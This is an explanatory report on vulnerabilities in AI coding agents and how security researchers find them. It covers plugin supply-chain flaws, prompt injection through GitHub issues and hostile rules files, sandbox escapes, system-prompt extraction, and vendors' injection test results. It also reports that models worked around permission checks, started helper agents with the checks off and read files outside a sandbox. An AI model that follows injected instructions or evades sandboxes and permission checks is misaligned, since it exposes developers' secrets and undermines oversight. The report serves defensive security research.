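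AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings on September 17. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site blocks the technique, but the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

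Google decided not to fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, and it advised users to move to Antigravity. Antigravity does not pin plugins in this way, so the flaw does not affect it, but installing plugins there is not obviously safer.

AIR's evidence that the flaw exists is strong, since two vendors changed their products in response, but its account of the scale is weaker. AIR claims in its headline that millions of agents are affected, which is roughly the number of people who use these tools. An attack works only if the victim has installed a plugin whose repository the attacker controls. For three of the four agents, that repository must also be on a site that permits the technique, and GitHub does not. The number of people who meet these conditions is probably far smaller.

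AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the world of AI agents, meaning the first that reaches users through the software they install. That is hard to accept given AIR's own SkillJacking research and the destructive prompt that a hacker planted in Amazon's Q extension in 2025. AIR's post also says that customers of its own plugin marketplace and filter were safe.

### Agents in automated build systems

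Some coding agents run without a developer present. GitHub projects can start jobs automatically when somebody files an issue (a public bug report or request) or proposes a change. Many teams now include a coding agent in these jobs to sort issues, review changes or write replies. Anyone with an account can file an issue on a public project, so a stranger can write part of the agent's prompt. The job often has access to passwords and keys, including one that can alter the project.

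Elad Meged of Novee attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in this setting and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A single hostile issue could start an attack, according to Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports that Meged found three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex, and that the vendors fixed them all before Novee published the details.

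When nobody is there to answer approval prompts, the harness has to make every security decision. Meged's attacks exploited decisions that were reasonable on their own. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he explains that the harness approves a command because the command only reads information, then later publishes the agent's output on the issue page by default. If the command has read a password, the two steps together publish it.

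In Claude Code, the flaws let an outsider run commands on the build server, read files and steal keys. Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's own build system with the default settings. Each time he reported a flaw, Anthropic fixed it and paid him, and he studied the fix to see what it still allowed. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that one later attack encoded the stolen data in requests to a page the attacker controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By the final round, Meged was extracting secrets without writing a file, leaving a log entry or connecting to a server of his own.

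Gemini CLI had the most serious flaw, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Meged used the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for jobs that handle text from strangers, but Gemini CLI did not enforce one of that configuration's restrictions when it ran a command. An attacker could steal a key that allowed changes to Gemini CLI's own source code. Anyone who later installed the altered version would have run the attacker's code, so an attack on a build server could spread to developers' laptops.

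The flaw in Codex was in its sandbox. OpenAI meant to make certain files read-only, but a mistake let the agent change AGENTS.md, the rules file that Codex reads when it starts work. In build systems where several stages share one folder, an injected instruction in the first stage could make Codex rewrite this file, and Codex would then follow the new rules in every later stage.

Meged says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported and that the company runs dozens of checks, and he does not accuse it of careless work. He objects to treating every report as a separate bug, because paying for each one suggests that the problem is closed when the underlying weakness remains. He prefers Google's approach of calling its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model". He recommends that the harness check again when a later step uses a result, rather than rely on an earlier decision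 that the command was safe. His criticism is more credible because he was criticising a system that had paid him several times.

The vendors had earlier warnings. In December 2025 the security company Aikido described the same type of attack on agents in GitHub jobs, which it called PromptPwnd. In April 2026 Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal keys after reading hostile titles and comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4, while Google paid Guan $1,337. GitHub first called its flaw a known limitation of the design, then reopened the report and paid $500. Guan got past all three of Copilot's separate protections against this kind of theft.

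### Sandbox escapes through trusted programs

A sandbox typically lets the agent write inside the project folder and protects everything else on the machine. But programs outside the sandbox regularly read that folder. For example, an editor extension looks there for the right version of a programming language, and a Git integration scans it for changes. If the agent writes a file that one of these programs treats as a command or a setting, the program may act on it with the developer's full permissions.

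In July 2026, Pillar Security published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In nearly all of them, the agent wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on it, so the agent didn't need to break the sandbox.

Most of the seven findings involved project files that the researchers consider effectively code, because another program will run them or load them as settings. In other cases, the limits on what the agent could do were poorly defined. One sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions, and an operating system has so many features that such a list will always miss some. Codex approved a Git command because its name was on a list of safe commands, although certain options let that command do more than read files. One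 finding affected three tools because their agents could all reach a background service that ran outside the sandbox and had wide access to the machine.

Cursor fixed the three flaws specific to its product. OpenAI fixed the Codex flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. The flaw in the background service also has a fix. Google praised the quality of the two Antigravity reports but downgraded both. It considered the flaws hard to exploit because an attacker would first have to fool the user or get them to trust a hostile project.

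Closing these routes one by one doesn't solve the general problem, because more programs read project files than a vendor can easily list. Cohen and colleagues advise vendors to ask for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start something automatically, and to run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. NVIDIA similarly recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. Vendors may hesitate to do this because it would also restrict useful features that need access to the rest of the machine. Pillar sells a product that watches for trusted programs picking up files that an agent wrote, and its study recommends that kind of monitoring. The fixes from Cursor and OpenAI are better evidence that the escapes were real than Pillar's description is.

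### Which of these flaws are new?

Most attacks that exploit flaws in project settings would still work if the tool contained no language model. According to the advisory for goose, the attacker's command ran before goose had contacted the model. The Hacker News' *Cursor Flaw Lets Malicious Cloned Repositories Trigger Windows Code Execution* (2026) points out that the flaw Mindgard found in Cursor on Windows, which involves a program planted in the project, doesn't depend on the model either.

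These are old bugs. Sonar, the software company that reported the Git problem in Claude Code in April 2026, noted that Visual Studio Code had the same trust-prompt bypass until version 1.63.1. That flaw has a 2021 CVE number, and Sonar noted a similar one in JetBrains' editors with a 2022 number. Manifold says the GitSpawn vulnerability is "not in the model, or in anything new". A company that launched a coding agent in 2026 could have tested it against those earlier flaws, and the known fix was to run nothing from a project until the developer agreed.

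The plugin flaw does not depend on a model either. Programs that install software libraries have long compared each download with an expected fingerprint, but the four agents skipped that comparison. The mistake is more dangerous in an agent because a plugin inherits the agent's access to the developer's files and accounts, and some of the agents update plugins without asking.

The other three groups depend on the model, but many of their parts are old. Marzouk's attacks used editor features that existed before AI assistants. Wiz found that agents in six coding tools could write outside the project through symbolic links, which make one file name stand for another. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes these links as decades old. Forever Security used a web page or a local file to get past the browsers built into five coding assistants, according to Help Net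 Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), and keeping web pages away from the rest of the computer is a basic job of any browser.

Coding agents give attackers a new way to get a hostile file onto a developer's machine. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers used to assume a person had written a project's settings and that somebody had probably reviewed them. Before agents, an attacker had to persuade someone to add the hostile file, or hide it in a project and wait. Now text in a web page or bug report can be enough to make an agent write the file on a machine the attacker has never accessed.

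The build system attacks come closest to being new, because an attacker can use a public bug report written in ordinary English to direct a program that holds a company's passwords. Meged nevertheless calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and locates the flaws in the harness. He is right that the harness is the part vendors can repair, since prompt injection itself has no patch. Repairing it means finding each place where a hijacked agent could do damage, and his repeated rounds with Anthropic suggest this is slow work even for a company that responds to every report.

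## How does a security firm look for these flaws?

Mindgard reported the flaw it found in Antigravity the day after Google released the editor. It also found four flaws in Cline, an open-source coding agent, during what it calls a brief audit. Testers can work this fast partly because they follow a similar routine on every product and partly because the products resemble one another. Mindgard has described its routine in several write-ups, and two researchers at Lumia Security, a firm that monitors companies' use of AI, have described theirs.

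### Installing the tool and looking for mismatches

The tester installs a new tool soon after its release, ideally on a virtual machine that holds nothing valuable, and begins with the default settings because most users keep them. Speed matters because Google's bounty programme, for example, pays only for the first report of a flaw. By November 25, a week after Antigravity's launch, the researchers Johann Rehberger and Adam Swanda had published their own findings about it.

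The tester then reads the vendor's documentation and checks each claim against what the program does. According to Google's documentation, Antigravity's agent could reach only the project folder and one folder belonging to the application. Mindgard found that the application used a different folder from the one Google named, and that a setting meant to stop the agent from writing outside the project did not stop it. A mismatch like this may only mean that a help page is outdated, but it shows the tester where the designers could be wrong about how the product works.

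Part of every coding tool runs on the developer's machine, so a tester can examine that part. Antigravity's program code is minified JavaScript, meaning Google removed the spacing and readable names, but a patient reader can still follow it. Mindgard used this code to work out how Antigravity ranks its sources of instructions, which Google had not documented.

*The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes an examination of Antigravity while it was running. It ran as two processes, the editor and a helper that handles the language model. The two had to communicate, so the researchers checked which network ports each had open. On Windows they found little of interest behind the ports. On a Mac they found an extra port that offered a web page to other devices on the network. The page contained the user's authentication token, which would let an outsider use the model as that user. Google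 paid a bounty and fixed the flaw in January 2026. The port was missing on Windows only because a bug kept that component from starting, so a tester who tried only Windows could easily have missed the flaw.

### Recovering the system prompt

Every request to the model includes the vendor's standing instructions, called the system prompt. Mindgard considers obtaining this text a key step in finding flaws in AI products. Cline's prompt is easy to get because its source code is public. In a closed product, testers may find the prompt in the client program or try to get the model to repeat it. In *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) began their tests of Cursor, Claude Code and other agents with this kind of "prompt stealing". They searched the recovered text for weak points in how each agent calls its tools, then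 attacked those points. Claude Code resisted hostile instructions placed only in a tool's description, but an attack that also used the tool's replies succeeded.

Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025) shows what a tester can learn from a system prompt. Cline's revealed that the model itself marks whether each command needs the user's approval. When Mindgard tried a risky command, Cline asked for approval. After Mindgard added a rules file to the project that influenced this marking, Cline ran the same command without asking. The system prompt also told the model to assume good intent and refuse only requests that clearly showed a harmful purpose, which gives an attacker a reason to make the purpose unclear.

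Based on cases like this, Mindgard argues that a system prompt is sensitive even when it contains no passwords. Its wording affects how the model uses tools, so Mindgard counts it as part of the product's defences. An attacker can guess some of the restrictions by chatting with the product, but the exact text also shows the finer conditions and lets the attacker look for contradictions and loopholes.

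OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose lists of software risks are a common reference for security teams, gave different advice. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. OWASP sees the danger in giving the model a job that ordinary software should do, such as checking permissions. It also expects attackers to discover most of the prompt's restrictions by using the product and watching its answers.

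The Cline case supports both positions. Knowing about the approval marking helped Mindgard write a rules file that worked. But Cline was vulnerable because it relied on the model's judgement, and hiding the prompt would at best have delayed the discovery of this weakness. If ordinary code had decided which commands needed approval, the public prompt would have been much less useful.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August that comes somewhat closer to Mindgard's view. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and also covers tool descriptions and retrieved documents. OWASP now treats exposure as an amplifier that makes other attacks more precise, and rates the worst cases critical. It still advises developers to assume that attackers will find everything in the prompt. An experiment could test whether probing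 alone reveals as much as the text itself by giving the prompt to only one of two teams. Mindgard's evidence comes from cases where it had the prompt.

### From a list of tools to a demonstration

Once the tester has the prompt and the program code, they list every source of instructions and who controls each one. Mindgard's list for Antigravity had six levels, from Google's safety policies down to the developer's typed messages. Whoever wrote the project controlled only one level, the project's rules and workflows, so an outsider would start there.

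The tester also lists the agent's tools and the check that applies to each, looking for actions that skip approval. File edits are an obvious place to look, as the IDEsaster attacks showed, and Mindgard found a flaw of this kind in Antigravity. In Cline, Mindgard found that a command the agent classed as safe could send a secret key to an outsider.

The tester then builds a harmless demonstration that proves the effect. In Antigravity, Mindgard's command only wrote a short text file to a temporary folder, which was enough to show that an outsider could choose the command.

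The attack still worked when Mindgard repeated it under the strictest settings, with automatic commands off, reviews required and access outside the project disabled. Testing under strict settings can decide whether a vendor accepts a report. Google already listed code execution with automatic commands allowed as a known issue, and it invited reports only about cases where they were off. The most severe of Rehberger's Antigravity findings needed the default automatic setting. When Google returned to Mindgard's report, it asked which review setting Mindgard had used.

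Researchers can try an attack that worked on one product against its rivals. Lumia had earlier found that an attacker with access to a computer could take authentication tokens from the desktop apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. When Antigravity came out, Magid and Kupchik tried the same attack on it and succeeded, but Google dismissed their report because the attacker must already have access to the machine. *Cline*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw that let an attacker leak files by getting the chat window to load an image from an outside server. Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in its Copilot chat application the year before.

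### What testers automate

Software can run the same test thousands of times, each time opening the tool on a clean machine, loading a hostile project, typing a request and recording what happens. It can also search for injected instructions that work, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many versions and adjusts them according to which ones succeed. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, attributes much of the success that researchers report to this kind of optimised text. His own handwritten attacks on browser agents all failed.

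Some testing firms, including Novee, also use AI models to look for flaws, but it's hard to tell from the published accounts how much of a given discovery came from a model.

According to the published accounts, people mostly did the reasoning between steps, as when Lumia inferred that two processes must have a channel between them. Current AI agents can probably do much of this too. The jobs that are harder to hand over to an agent are deciding whether the vendor ever promised to prevent a behaviour, making sure a test does not touch anybody else's data, and taking responsibility for what goes into the report. People also need to check automated scoring, because a program that miscounts successes will repeat the error across thousands of tests.

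### The experiment in *Your AI, My Shell*

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which hostile rules files hijacked Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 41% to 84% of attacks. The researchers built the 314 hostile instructions from a public library of small tests that security teams run to see whether their alarms detect known attack techniques. The instructions cover 70 techniques, including searching for passwords, creating user accounts and disabling security services. The researchers removed words that would have revealed a harmful purpose.

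Their software then opened the coding tool, loaded one of five real projects, asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and logged every command for up to three minutes. They tested Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, with all 314 instructions in all five projects. They tested four other combinations of tool and model with the same instructions in one project, for 2,826 tests in total.

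| Tool | Model | Attacks that succeeded in the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.2.2 | chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Cursor 1.2.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.102 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The researchers had set both tools to approve their own commands, so the rates show how often an agent obeyed a hostile rules file, but not how often a developer reading approval prompts would have stopped it. A single attack-related command could count as a success even if the attack did not finish. About 90% of the attacks counted as successes did everything intended, and counting only those would lower the highest rate from 84% to roughly 75%. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the automatic scoring 99.1% accurate.

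The wording of the attacks strongly affected whether they succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19 depending on the phrasing of the text around the hostile instruction. A vendor could therefore get a reassuring result by testing with an unconvincing attack.

### Newer measurements

Newer versions have long since replaced Cursor 1.2.2 and VS Code 1.102. The 2026 follow-up by Liu and colleagues mentions later flaws that Cursor fixed in versions 2.0 and 2.3. Researchers have since measured newer tools and models in different ways.

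Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, studied how the developer's request affects the outcome of an attack. They planted data-stealing code in the setup or test files of 20 real projects and asked Codex to do ordinary jobs in them. They ran each job in an isolated container with a fake secret and counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached a dummy server. *CARI* (2026) reports attacks first built against a simple research agent and then tried on commercial ones. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) is an automated red-teaming system that its developers also ran on Codex and Claude Code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected real hostile instructions that people had left on GitHub and replayed them offline against five then-current models.

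| Study | Tool and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 45.5% when running tests, 8.6% when fixing bugs |
| *CARI* | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| *CARI* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | five models, outside the tools | about 20% for one small, fast model; the other four resisted |

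Two of the studies tested Claude Code with the same model and measured attack success rates of 59% and 17%. The choice of attacks probably explains most of that gap, so a success rate depends on the attack at least as much as on the tool. In *CARI*, some attacks worked every time on both commercial agents, while the success rates of two others fell to zero. Success rates fell most for attacks whose text openly named sensitive files or commands.

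The developer's request matters more in some attacks than in others. In the 2025 experiment, varying the request made little difference, because the agent found and followed the rules file whatever the task. Zhu and colleagues hid hostile code in files that the agent would run only during certain tasks. An agent asked to run the tests also ran the hostile code, and seldom warned the user. Adding security instructions made Codex warn users more often but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

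The results from real attacks on GitHub are more encouraging, since the stronger models usually refused the hostile instructions or pointed them out. But the model that failed is the small, cheap kind that teams tend to choose for sorting every new bug report, and bug reports are the easiest way for strangers to reach an agent. The attacks were also crude, so they test a model less thoroughly than a researcher who keeps adjusting an attack.

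Saban's results were similarly uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 of his multi-step attacks on web browsing tasks, but on a coding benchmark the same models followed hostile skills in up to 100% of cases. He also points out that the high rates in published papers come mostly from retired models and from the weakest model in each comparison. Even the newer measurements above are mostly of models that their makers have since replaced.

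### Testing when results vary between runs

An attack that exploits how a tool loads project settings usually works every time. Prompt injection is less predictable because a language model's output can vary randomly for the same input, so testers have to run the same attack many times and report how often it succeeds.

An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. If it works in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that it works at least once in *n* independent sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 5% chance per session therefore has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 sessions, which is not many for a popular project.

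A run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An attack that works 9.5% of the time will still fail 30 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 30 failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 10%. Ruling out a 5% rate with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299. Saban calculates that his 140 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.6%. He uses a slightly stricter method, which would put the limit for 30 failures at 11.6%.

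These formulas assume that the sessions are independent and alike, which real sessions often are not. If an attack works only when the agent runs the tests, repeating a bug-fixing session in which it doesn't run them 300 times will not expose the attack. Testers have to vary the task, the settings and the model as well as repeat the run.

Researchers with limited money have to choose between testing many situations and repeating each test. Liu and colleagues ran each test once, and Zhu and colleagues also spread their 1,920 runs across many situations. This gives a good estimate of the average, to within about four percentage points for each type of task in Zhu's case. It is much less useful for judging any single attack, so a vendor that wants to know whether a fix worked has to run that attack many times. Small samples also make comparisons between tools unreliable. If *AutoRedClaw* used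 30 cases per tool here, as in its other tests, it recorded seven successes for Codex and five for Claude Code, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A bounty can depend on how often an attack works. OpenAI requires a prompt injection reported to its safety programme to work at least 50% of the time. This keeps out reports that its staff could not reproduce, but it also excludes an attack that works 5% of the time, which would probably succeed at least once in 50 sessions. Ten runs are too few to settle whether an attack meets the threshold, since one that works half the time will succeed four times or fewer in more than a third of ten-run tests.

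### What a good report contains

A useful report lets the vendor reproduce the flaw. It lists the product, the exact version, the operating system, the model and every relevant setting. It gives the steps in order, a harmless demonstration, and the number of attempts and successes. It also explains which of the product's rules the behaviour breaks, because the vendor may otherwise close the report as intended behaviour.

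Careful testers also report what they have not tested. Mindgard tried its Cline attacks on two models and wrote that others were probably affected, but that it had not checked this rigorously.

The public notice usually comes later and is shorter. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) has fields for the vendor, product, summary, timeline and finder's credit. According to its timeline, Mindgard found the flaw on August 24, 2025, told Cline three days later and published the notice on November 18.

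### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a copy of a program on one's own laptop carries less legal risk than attacking a company's servers. But a coding tool constantly exchanges data with its vendor's servers, and the terms of service may forbid taking the program apart or trying to bypass its protections. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and warned that companies often block safety research with restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws.

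In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. The policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also leaves unclear how much work on AI systems counts as security research, since a tester may be studying unwanted behaviour rather than a conventional break-in.

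Companies can reduce the risk by offering a safe harbour, a published promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow the rules. HackerOne (2026) announced a standard version for AI research in January. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that companies adopting it agree to treat such research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. HackerOne's documentation also includes an older statement for conventional security research. A coding tool can have both AI and conventional security flaws, so a tester needs to check which statement the vendor has adopted.

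A vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers doesn't bind other companies, and coding tools often rely on their models, plugins and services. GitHub's terms partly address this. Before GitHub passes technical details of a report to an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets that party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. GitHub's own promise covers accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, so a researcher who read other people's data after proving the flaw would probably lose that protection.

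## How much testing is done before a tool is released?

Researchers found almost all the published flaws in products that people were already using. Mindgard tested Antigravity after its launch, Check Point studied a version of Claude Code that anyone could install, and the critical flaws that Lazzaro reviewed at the end of 2025 were in tools that developers already used widely. Vendors also test before a release, but they publish mostly about how they test the language model and much less about how they test the program around it.

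### What vendors do before a release

The main public records of early testing are system cards, the documents that AI developers publish with a new model to report its abilities and risks. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Google also relies on its own staff. Google DeepMind (2025) described software that the company built to attack its Gemini models constantly, partly because finding weaknesses by hand was slow. Google runs such attacks against both current and future versions of Gemini. It also has specialists who play the attacker against Workspace, which is office software, not a coding tool.

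Employees often use a new model before customers do. Anthropic monitors this pilot use, and with Fable 5.1 it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. They matter for a coding tool because the permission checks failed without an outside attack.

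Anthropic also brings in outside testers. For Claude Opus 5.5, these included Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Frontier Design, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the next model, Fable 5.2. Testers like these mostly study something other than flaws in coding tools. METR, for example, tested whether Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research. Testers may also receive a different version from the one on sale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

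Outsiders can still catch flaws that a vendor's own staff miss. One partner saw Fable 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then found that Fable 5, an earlier model, had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had not caught it.

Some researchers get early access through private bounties. In 2024 Anthropic invited a group to attack an unreleased safety system, with rewards of up to $15,000, but it was looking for ways to make the model give dangerous answers rather than for flaws in a coding tool. Anthropic's June 2026 system card lists a live bug bounty among its prompt injection tests. Google refers to special events and grants that may involve unreleased products, and its new rule on automatic publication does not apply to reports from them.

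A vendor can also release a tool in stages, starting with a preview or beta version. This limits the harm from flaws only if few people can install it. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 treat research previews and betas as "non-core" for the first month, which probably means smaller rewards. If so, researchers have less reason to examine a product when it is new and the public has had the least time to find its flaws.

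Checks before release can also fail. According to Lazzaro, a version of Amazon's Q extension containing a hacker's destructive prompt passed Amazon's verification and stayed available for two days.

### What the system cards report about prompt injection

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

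The card for Fable 5.1 includes two kinds of injection test, both run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests in attacking AI models. One uses a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from those contests, spread over 37 scenarios. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the coding scenarios the 15-attempt rate was 0.3%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the public versions of those models, so their figures come from after release.

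Scores on this test depend on which attacks are in it. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 with 15 attempts in July. The rate in the September card was 4.8%, probably because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

The other test uses Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan ran the test with and without "probes", programs that check each tool call's results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. It also built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

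| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but Fable 5.1 resisted the stronger attacker better. Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

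Most of Fable 5.1's failures came from an older model, Opus 4.8. When a safety classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, and text from a prompt injection attack can easily look like hacking. In the stronger test, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through it. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself. The safeguard against hacking had therefore made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

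Anthropic calls the conditions of the Shade tests deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up and that repeated attempts may give them away. This is a reasonable caution about the absolute numbers, but it applies less to coding tools. An attacker can install the same tool with the same default settings, practise in private, and then put the finished text where thousands of agents will read it.

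Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test included, although in some circumstances it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding.

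OpenAI's published test for Codex was easier. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex ignored 98% of the injected instructions, the same score as its predecessor. Some of the example instructions told the agent to stop work early or add a particular word to its answer, which is much less harmful than stealing a key. Because both scores are so close to the maximum, they are also of little use for judging which model is safer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes training a later coding model to resist injection, with a sandbox and network limits as further protection.

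Schneier's outside comparison from July put the strongest GPT-5.6 model at 20.0% within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5. OpenAI has become more cautious about how much it can prove with its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

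Google told Lazzaro that it trains Gemini against injection attacks and uses rules to allow, block or question an agent's planned actions, but its statement included no success rates.

### What these tests miss

Attackers who study the finished product often do better than the test results suggest. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in its default auto mode, and he put the attack's success rate at 80%, according to Willison (2026). In a few cases, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the hostile code. The older Shade attacker had succeeded in only 0.39% of its attempts on Opus 5 with probes. The two rates measure different things because Rehberger repeated one attack he already knew could work, but a real attacker would do the same.

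The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, also got unauthorised code to run through Claude Code and Codex while the agents were searching software for flaws. Its demonstration included Sonnet 5, the model that did best against both versions of Shade when the probes were off.

A low attack rate is also no evidence about flaws that don't depend on the model, such as GitSpawn and Plugin4Shell. Anthropic says in the card's alignment section that its testing centres on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code.

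Anthropic tests some of the surrounding safeguards against prompt injection, but the coverage is uneven. In its browser tests, auto mode reduced the attack success rate from 2.64% to zero across 110 scenarios. Its coding results include the probes but not the classifier that reviews the agent's actions, so they don't measure the attack success rate in auto mode.

Rehberger criticized Antigravity for relying too much on the model behaving well. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he calls a model's refusals "suggestions, and not a security boundary". His attacks on Antigravity worked with both Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a better score for one of the models would not have made the editor secure.

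The tests can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan found that some results labelled as runs without reasoning in earlier system cards came from models that were reasoning step by step. Anthropic corrected the error, but readers of the earlier cards could hardly have noticed it. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

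A vendor could fill much of the gap with ordinary software tests. It could keep a hostile project for each known trick and open them all in every new version to see whether a program starts before the developer has agreed. Vendors may already do this, but it is hard to tell from what they publish.

### Why outsiders rarely see the results

Researchers who get early access usually must accept limits on what they publish. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers from revealing even that a flaw exists without the company's written permission. Companies that hire testers usually keep the results private.

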